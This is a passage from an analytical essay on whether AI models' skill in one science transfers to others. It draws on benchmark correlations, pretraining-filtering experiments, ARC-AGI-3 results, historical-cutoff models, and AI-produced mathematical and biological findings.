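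Across the 14 models, physics and chemistry scores correlate at about 0.92. Biology scores correlate less strongly, at about 0.52 with physics and 0.56 with chemistry, and even those correlations depend on three Gemini models that did well in all three sciences. Without them, the correlation between physics and chemistry is still 0.88, but biology's correlation with either falls to about 0.2. Seed 2.0 Pro, for example, is among the weaker models in physics and nearly the best in biology.

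This could mean that biology draws on different abilities, but the exams also differ in other ways. The biology score comes from a single 2023 contest, which a program marked against an answer key. In physics and chemistry, a language model awarded partial credit for written solutions, so any writing habit that earned higher marks from that model would have raised both scores. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.2 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

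Results from another benchmark suggest that the exam is at least part of the cause. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports scores by subfield for 28 models. Among the 14 best, accuracy in analytical chemistry correlates with accuracy in molecular biology at about 0.80.

Models' performance can vary more within a science than between sciences. In Zhao and colleagues' results, models earned 78.4% of the available points in physical chemistry but only 34.7% in stereochemistry, which concerns how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. The models often recalled the right type of reaction but attached a group of atoms in the wrong position. Working out how layers of rock folded may have more in common with stereochemistry than with the rest of chemistry, so a model's average chemistry score could be a poor predictor of its performance in geology.

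The kind of task also matters. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares six models. On multiple-choice questions, they ranked in the same order in biology and physics. When they had to predict dates, their rankings in the two sciences were again nearly the same, but the model that had ranked first on multiple choice came fourth in biology and fifth in physics. Similar performance across sciences can also mean that a model is weak in all of them. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, Gemini 3 Pro was right about 26% of the time in chemistry, 24% in biology and 26% in physics.

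### Why scores would rise together anyway

Newer models usually have more compute and more data on every subject. Suppose physics and chemistry share no machinery at all. Across a leaderboard, general progress spreads the scores in each subject with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, unrelated between the two subjects, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between physics and chemistry is then

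15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9

This is roughly what the olympiads show, even though learning physics doesn't help with chemistry in this example. The olympiad models came out within six months of each other, so their age explains less than it would on a longer list. But their developers' budgets and data may still have differed greatly.

Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. On an older leaderboard, removing what size predicted lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to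 0.48.

Neither correction isolates shared machinery. If newer and larger models reason better in general, correcting for date or size removes part of what the researchers are looking for. And models of the same age and size can still differ in how much good data their developers collected, which would keep scores in different sciences correlated after the correction.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, since the company's focus on computer tasks did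 not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials science, provides stronger evidence that specialised data matters. Further training in materials science alone raised a small Qwen model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models of late 2026, scored 53.7%, which is within the margin of error of the small model's score. This fits the contingent world, although the benchmark's makers also designed the training, so it may suit their test unusually well. If the adapted model had also improved in biology, that would be evidence for the deep world instead.

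To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models trained with equal compute on different data. Suppose they train 50 models of the same size on 100 billion tokens each. They set the amounts of physics and chemistry independently for each model and fill the rest with text unrelated to either. Differences in compute then can't explain why some models score higher in both sciences. If the sciences share nothing, a model's chemistry score should depend only on how much chemistry was in its training data. If extra physics raises the chemistry score while the amount of chemistry stays fixed, learning physics helps with chemistry.

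Part of this method already exists. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers varied which documents they selected for training but always kept the same percentage of the tokens, so that the comparison was fair. However, they chose documents that resembled the test, and a study of transfer would have to exclude those.

Unequal preparation can also hide a shared ability. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), researchers gave every model some training on a test's type of question before scoring it. The models' rankings on two mathematics tests had disagreed, but they matched much better after this training. Some of the uneven results on leaderboards may therefore reflect which question formats a model has practised.

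### Jagged and strange intelligence

Several writers think that a single scale of ability is misleading for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a long-established psychological theory to divide human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. A well-educated adult would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, 4 for vision, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

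This profile is jagged, but it doesn't show that a model's ability differs from one science to another. Knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology makes up only 2 percentage points of the total. A model with poor vision and no lasting memory could have the same handicaps in every science, and its scores across the sciences would then stay close together.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that skill at one task doesn't predict skill at similar ones in AI the way it often does in people. For example, adding irrelevant details to school-level word problems made models do much worse. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190.

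The high correlations between benchmarks do not by themselves refute Mitchell, because they concern averages over many questions. A model can score 90% in both physics and chemistry and still miss questions in each that no competent student would get wrong. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes a measure that distinguishes a model that solves every easy problem and no hard ones from a model that solves half of each. The two can have the same average, but only the first has a predictable limit. Knowing where that limit lies is especially useful to a developer who wants to use a chemistry model in geology.

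In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no human shows. They also argue that any single score for general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. In the olympiad results, the choice of weights changes which of two models ranks higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Seed 2.0 Pro by 77.1% to 69.4% when every contest counts equally, but Seed leads by 75.6% to 75.3% when every science counts equally, because biology then counts for a third of the total instead of a thirteenth.

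The argument works well against a precise ranking of models, but less well against the idea that models use some of the same mechanisms across sciences. Similarly, it may be impossible to rank two athletes fairly across ten sports, even though strong lungs help in most of them.

Some of the weaknesses in these accounts have lessened since 2025. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 easily leads on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. Models also have less trouble with pictures. Zhao and colleagues gave 12 models a small set of olympiad questions that depend on pictures. The models scored 72.8% with the pictures, 71.7% with accurate descriptions of them, and 49.9% with neither. If interpreting the pictures were the main problem, the descriptions should have helped much more than the pictures did. In chemistry, the models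 scored 5 points higher with the pictures than with the descriptions.

Other weaknesses have lasted longer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on its test of factual recall but did worse than other leading models on hallucination, meaning confident false answers. Mitchell's evidence on irrelevant details comes from models of 2025 and earlier, so it can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would get the kiwi problem wrong.

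GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is the most important one in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile for the claim that a system expert in one science learns others faster. A chemist who moves into geology remembers last week's mistakes, but a model that forgets its mistakes when a conversation ends would have to learn geology through further training or reread its notes every time.

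## Learning a field that was missing from training

Language models have been trained on a lot of geology, so a fair test of the faster-learning claim needs a subject missing from the training data. Researchers have removed a field from the pretraining data, given a model the only grammar book for an obscure language, invented worlds and games with their own rules, and trained models only on text written up to a certain year.

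### Removing a field from pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters and kept dual-use biology, meaning research that someone could also misuse, out of the data for some of them. They wanted to make downloadable models safer. A program searched every document for the field's technical terms, and the strictest filter discarded each document that contained two or more, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

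The unfiltered model scored about 50% on a public multiple-choice test of the field, where guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so O'Brien and colleagues also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of other school and university subjects, reading comprehension and common sense.

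The gap remained after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text from the missing field. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about five years to finish that much text.

When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, however, the filtered models did well on questions about the field. The researchers used another model to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The result shows that the filtered models could read unfamiliar science and find an answer in it, which is much easier than reasoning about the field.

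Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed a larger field, medicine, from the training data while keeping biology. They filtered single tokens, so a biology article that mentioned a treatment lost only that part. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text equally well.

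This handicap grew with model size, whereas one might expect larger models to close more of the gap if good reasoning could make up for missing knowledge. But the comparison puts the larger filtered models at a disadvantage, because the larger unfiltered models also learned more medicine, and predicting medical text requires medical vocabulary. Even a good biologist would predict such text badly without ever having seen the name of a disease or a drug.

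Both experiments support the idea that training data make the difference between an expert and a non-expert, since the filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and differed mainly in that data. This agrees with Bensinger's view that knowledge is the main thing a capable system lacks in the other sciences. But the missing knowledge can be extensive. The models' knowledge of biology did not give them knowledge of medicine, and 300 million tokens did not make up for what the filter had removed in the earlier experiment.

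These models were small by the standards of late 2026, and their further training consisted of papers. A stronger model that practised on problems and got feedback might need far less further training. The tests also rely heavily on facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. The strictest filter removed many harmless documents, perhaps including some that would have made the later papers easier to learn from.

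O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false documents about the field, hoping to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The false documents can't have taught them correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions. A small rise in geology scores after training on chemistry could have the same cause, so it may not be evidence of transfer.

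Testing whether an expert learns a new field faster requires comparing an expert with a beginner, which neither study does. Researchers could make this comparison by removing geology from the pretraining data of two models and chemistry from only one of them. They would then teach geology to both models and count the tokens each needed to reach a given score.

Removing a field completely from training data is difficult, because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

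### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. On a 100-point measure of how closely the letters match a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

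*Back to School* (2024) notes that the models could read only part of the book at once. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) used models that could take in the whole book to find out which parts helped. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences with their translations, and very little from the explanations of grammar. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation program, further trained on example sentences, did about as well as a language model with the book.

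This matters for science because a textbook can state in one line a principle that would take hundreds of examples to convey. A student who reads that a fault is younger than the rocks it cuts can apply the rule immediately. If a model learns only from examples, it will need many, and a young science has few. But these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because they come from models of 2024 and earlier, which had little or no training in extended reasoning.

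### Changing the rules

A model can't have memorised the physics of a world that someone has just made up. Suppose gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r and speed v, with k standing for the strength of the star's pull,

v²/r = k/r³, so v = √k / r

The length of its year is the circumference divided by the speed:

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√k

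Suppose a question states an altered physical law under which a planet twice as far out would have a year four times as long. In the real world, the year would be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long. A model that answers 2.8 has relied on Kepler's law, while one that answers 4 has probably applied the new law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests leading models this way. Such a test fairly represents what a chemist does in geology when the mathematics is familiar and the laws are not, but it leaves out discovering the law, because the question supplies it.

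*Nothing from Something* (2026) examines whether a model can supply a missing concept itself. The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models on arithmetic with zero removed, then gave them problems that required it. The models had difficulty with these problems. Those also trained on ordinary language did better, which looks like transfer from language to mathematics. But English has many words for absence, such as "none" and "empty", so the language training may have given the models the missing concept rather than improved their reasoning.

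A programming language is a more realistic example of an unfamiliar system of rules. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model called talkie on text published before 1931, when no digital computer existed. They showed it and other models with the same cut-off a few randomly chosen Python functions and asked for new ones, and some of the resulting programs worked.

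The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each attempt would meet that standard 63% of the time. So the experiment shows that a model can learn some programming from a handful of examples, but not that it can program reliably.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a collection of small turn-based games that come with no rules and no stated goal. The player has to try things, work out what the game is about and then win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score on each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a good human player who is also new to the game:

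level score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the person scores 25%. A system that takes fewer actions than the person can score up to 115% on a level.

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state.

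*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores as of early December. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, the first model to do so, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5%, both using an adapter that keeps a model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard software, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, they scored 70.3% and 49.8% respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the standard software with 81.2%, replacing Claude Opus 5, which led earlier in the year.

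Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect September score to the adapter. She reports that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, so the September figures may have shifted a little. The adapter clearly makes a large difference, and in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning and condensing long histories. But the adapter doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the model still has to discover them. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so scores with the adapter are arguably fairer for comparing the model with human players, though the standard software is better for comparing models with each other.

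These results are the best evidence so far that a machine can learn something unfamiliar as efficiently as a person. They don't show that expertise in any science helped, because nobody compared models that differed only in their scientific training. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after the first poor results.

A science is also much harder to explore than a game. The games require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, and each action gets an immediate response, whereas a geologist can't watch a river wear down a mountain range over a million years. The games' scores also don't count thinking time, so a system that learned geology from few observations could still use an enormous amount of computation.

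### Rediscovering relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an early attempt at something similar. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of observations that physicists of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which shows that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.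 It usually failed, often by imitating the style of old physics books without making sense of the phenomena.

Hla's test was harder than Hassabis's in one way, because Einstein had already published special relativity by 1911. It was easier in another, because the elevator thought experiment is one of the main steps towards general relativity.

The failure is little evidence of what a strong reasoner could do, because models trained only on old text are still weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. Guessing scores about 25%. A pre-1900 model called GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, the paper's own pre-1914 model scored 27.9%, and talkie scored 35.6%. A much smaller modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6%. Unfamiliar modern wording may explain part of the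 difference, but a model that can barely answer school science questions will not produce a new theory of gravity.

The main obstacle is the small amount of text. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, about 1% of the amount Olmo 3 trained on. Their one dedicated collection of scientific papers contributed 70 million tokens, although the books they collected also include science.

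Later knowledge also leaks into the training data through library stamps, editors' notes and wrongly dated documents. Talkie could name the American president in 1936, and Zhang reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s. Even one modern preface that mentions Einstein could ruin the experiment. To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues measured how probable each model rated descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models gave lower probabilities to events after the cut-off, whereas a modern Llama model gave about equal probabilities to events from all periods. This suggests that the cut-offs mostly work, but it can't rule out a leak about one particular theory.

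Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a better model of the same kind would succeed. His argument in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) depends on distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out the consequences of premises, induction finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Einstein needed abduction, because he had too few observations for induction and deduction could only start from his premises, not produce them. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences once it had Einstein's assumptions, but considers it "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

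Existing theories of learning don't explain how Einstein found his premises, but this doesn't prove that a language model can't find such premises. A model can propose a thousand hypotheses and deduce what follows from each. Experiments would have to show whether this is enough.

One experiment supports Zahavy's worry. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. It came up with a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. A model like this may have learned something useful about the systems it has seen, but it has no single rule to apply to a new one, which is what transfer between sciences needs. However, the model was specialised, so the result may not hold for a general language model that can write down an equation and check it.

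A model's failure on Hassabis's test would not refute the transfer argument. Almost no physicist of 1911 could have passed the test, but many learned general relativity once Einstein had published it. The faster-learning claim is about learning theories that have already been published. A better use of a historical model would be to give it a modern textbook and see whether it learned faster than an equally large model that had read less physics.

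### Learning in the prompt and lasting learning

Some of the experiments trained the model further, which changes its parameters and makes what it learns available in every later conversation. In others the model learned from a prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged, so the learning lasts only for that conversation unless other software stores it.

| Subject | Withheld from training | Supplied later | Amount supplied | Result | Lasting change? |
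|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, further training | Documents with the field's terms | Scientific text on the field | Up to 300 million tokens | Gap remained | Yes |
| Dual-use biology, answer in prompt | Documents with the field's terms | Abstract of a paper | One abstract per question | Did well | No |
| Medicine | Medical tokens | Only general practice with test questions | No medical textbook | Near chance on medical exams | No medical retraining |
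| Kalamang | Nearly all text in the language | Grammar book, word list and example sentences | About one book | Below a human learner in 2023 | No |
| Python | Text from 1931 onwards | Sample programs | A few | Some correct programs in 100 attempts | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and goals of the test games | Chance to play | Often fewer actions than a person needed | Up to 100% | No |
| Modern physics | Text from 1900 onwards | Observations and a thought experiment | A few prompts | Mostly failed | No |

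The models did best when everything they needed fitted into the prompt or could be discovered in a short session. The contrast is clearest in the two rows for dual-use biology, where providing one abstract worked and 300 million tokens of further training did not. These figures don't measure how efficient the two methods are, because the abstract contained the answer to the question, while the training had to prepare the model for questions it had not seen.

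Written notes can make learning in the prompt last longer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games without training on them. It tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code in files. The files remain when the model runs out of room in its prompt. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model and a single graphics processor.

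A chemistry system could keep a notebook on geology in the same way. This would avoid the forgetting that Yang and colleagues saw when they trained a model on a second subject, because the parameters that hold the system's knowledge of chemistry would not change. But the system would have to reread the relevant notes for every task, whereas experienced geologists recognise a formation without looking anything up. In a large field, it would also need to know some geology already to find the right page.

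The notebook is most promising in a new or thinly documented science, which is also where the transfer argument matters most. Everything written about such a field might fit into a single prompt. The system would have to learn the rest by experiment, and experiments on rocks take longer to give results than games do.

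## What specialised and general systems have done in the sciences

Bensinger predicted that developers would build general reasoners before narrow systems able to do a whole science. AI has now contributed to enough research for a first comparison. Narrow systems were the first to succeed at some important single tasks, and by late 2026 general-purpose models had produced new results in several fields. But neither kind can yet do everything a working chemist or biologist does.

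### AlphaFold and the rest of biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Biologists can easily read the order of amino acids from a gene. But working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026).

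AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. The first version was the best in its field in 2018 but too inaccurate to be useful to scientists. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in 2020, and a free database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on science, thinks the problem suited AI because it had a vast number of possible shapes, a clear measure of success and decades of laboratory results to learn from.

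Much of biology lacks the clear measure, the data or both. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. It can't explain why a drug that fits its target fails in patients, or decide which experiment to run next. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but how proteins move and what roles they play are still open problems. So even within one science, a system can be expert at one task and of little use for another that involves the same molecules.

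Google DeepMind reused some of what AlphaFold learned to build AlphaMissense, a model that estimates whether swapping one amino acid for another is harmless or likely to cause disease. It bases this estimate on how well evolution has preserved that part of the protein and how the change would affect the structure. A model of protein structure therefore helped with a problem in medical genetics, but people had to see the connection and build a new model.

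For materials, the company built another system, GNoME. It learned from about 48,000 known stable materials and proposed 2.2 million new ones, of which it predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Like the networks for Go and chess, AlphaFold and GNoME are separate systems from the same company, and AlphaFold's mastery of proteins did not enable it to predict crystals.

### Models that learn from measurements

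Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that started in 2023, is trying to build broader models by training them on simulations and on measurements from scientific instruments. Its founder, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho, makes the faster-learning claim by comparing this to learning languages: "If you know seven languages, then the eighth is easy to pick up," she says in Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*.

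One of its models is Walrus, whose vortex features Fear and colleagues manipulated. Tompa reports that Walrus's training data cover 19 physical scenarios and that the model can handle merging stars, sound waves and colonies of bacteria.

*Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) describes a direct test of transfer between domains. One model trains on domain A and then on domain B, while another trains only on B with the same total amount of computing. For example, the first might spend 600 hours on ocean currents and 400 on airflow around wings, while the second spends all 1,000 on wings. If the first predicts airflow better, the 600 hours on ocean currents helped more than another 600 on wings. The result is most convincing if there is enough data on wings to fill 1,000 hours without repetition.

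Ho reports that small and medium-sized tests of this kind have favoured mixed training. Models that first learned from biological fluids or ocean simulations did better in aerodynamics or astrophysics. She gives no figures, so the gain could be large or barely noticeable. The transfer was also between fluid problems, and fluids obey much the same equations in an ocean and around a wing. These results are good evidence for transfer between closely related problems but little evidence about chemistry and geology.

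In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained Polymathic AI's astronomy model on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars, in 39 types of data ranging from images to the spectra of starlight. They hid parts of the data and trained the model to predict them from the rest. They then froze the model and trained a small add-on to sort galaxies into ten classes, such as spirals and merging galaxies, using about 8,000 labelled images, a fifth held back for testing.

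| Model | Training before the galaxy task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AION-1, 800 million parameters | Astronomical data of 39 types | 87.2 |
| EfficientNet | None | 80.0 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 71.4 |
| ZooBot | About 300,000 galaxy images for a related, harder task | 89.6 |

AION-1 beat the network trained from scratch by 7.2 points, which shows that pretraining can help when labelled examples are scarce. But its pretraining data included about 122 million galaxies from the survey that supplied the test images, so its lead may come from those galaxies rather than from the breadth of its training. DINOv2 was pretrained on a great variety of pictures and still did worse than the network trained from scratch, although the researchers had to convert the telescope images into ordinary colour pictures for it, and only the network trained from scratch could have all its weights adjusted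 to the task. ZooBot, the most specialised of the four, did best.

Parker and colleagues also trained versions of AION-1 without the star data from the Gaia space telescope. Including that data made the models worse at predicting galaxy data, even though galaxies consist largely of stars. The most likely reason is that the models trained for a fixed number of steps, so adding star data left fewer steps for galaxy data. Still, this is one of the few direct measurements of how training on one kind of scientific data affects performance on another.

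Miles Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Cambridge who helped start Polymathic AI, sees the most promise in problems with few examples. In a February 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, he suggests training a model on simulations to learn most of the physics, then adjusting it with a few experiments. He also warns that machine learning tends to do badly on data unlike its training data. Broad training reduces this problem mainly by making less of the data unfamiliar. On that account, a model that does well in a new field may simply have trained on something very similar.

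### Hundreds of results in mathematics

General-purpose language models have produced more varied results than any of these systems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, all produced by one unreleased model, on 372 open problems in number theory, geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

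The model made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it attempted, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. Another 27% of the 372 were special cases. People had posed the problems, and OpenAI chose which ones to try. It published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

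In one of the strongest results, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the proof implies that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, unproved at the time, is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

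Many of the manuscripts come with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the check is only as good as the statement written in Lean. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless translation that used Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

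About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

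AI models have produced proofs that were new to specialists. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. A model proved it with a recursive construction that she found bizarre and unlike the ones she knew. This makes it hard to argue that the model was only retrieving published proofs, but it doesn't show which parts of its training made the invention possible.

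### A theorem about quantum computers

A month later, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how many fewer bits of its input a quantum computer needs to read than a classical one to answer a yes-or-no question. The probability that a quantum program answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with a degree of at most twice the number of reads.

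Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives the statement that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. If a polynomial of degree d always lies between 0 and 1 and its value varies appreciably from one input to another, then at least one bit has an influence of at least

1 / (a polynomial in d)

The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of bits. The average of 10,000 random bits isn't a counterexample, even though its degree is 1 and changing any bit moves it by only 0.0001. This average almost always stays within about 0.01 of one half, so it doesn't vary enough for the conjecture to apply.

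When an influential bit exists, an ordinary computer can read it first and then look for the next one, so on most random inputs it needs at most polynomially more reads than a quantum computer. Aaronson says most specialists had expected this. Quantum computers keep their large advantage on problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers.

PSI's research system used copies of an Anthropic model that was not available to the public, according to its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system found a proof on the third day and later improved it twice. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, and Lean checked the complete proof. David Turturean of PSI, who had built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility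 for it. Four Stanford researchers who had earlier solved a special case called the proof a major result and began writing a simpler explanation.

### An enzyme system and a robot

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a biological claim from 2026 was harder to settle. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown by early October, since determining it takes laboratory work as well as a DNA search.

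The originality of the finding is also in dispute. In CNN (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New York Times (2026), *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

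If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did a huge and useful search but less of the scientific thinking. Their work would then resemble AlphaFold's more than a biologist's, because people would have decided what to look for.

Language models can also control a body, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave several general-purpose models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks to perform with it. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

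A 61% success rate is impressive for a language model, but laboratory work requires many successes in a row. If an experiment consisted of five such tasks and the model had an independent 61% chance at each, it would complete the experiment only 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the time. Spills, worn equipment and missing labels could lower that rate further in a real laboratory.

### One system trained on everything

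These results come from several models built by two companies, and no single model is known to have produced them all. But the models are all large language models. This kind of system can evidently learn number theory, quantum computing, genetics and some control of a robot, which is strong evidence for the shared-learner claim.

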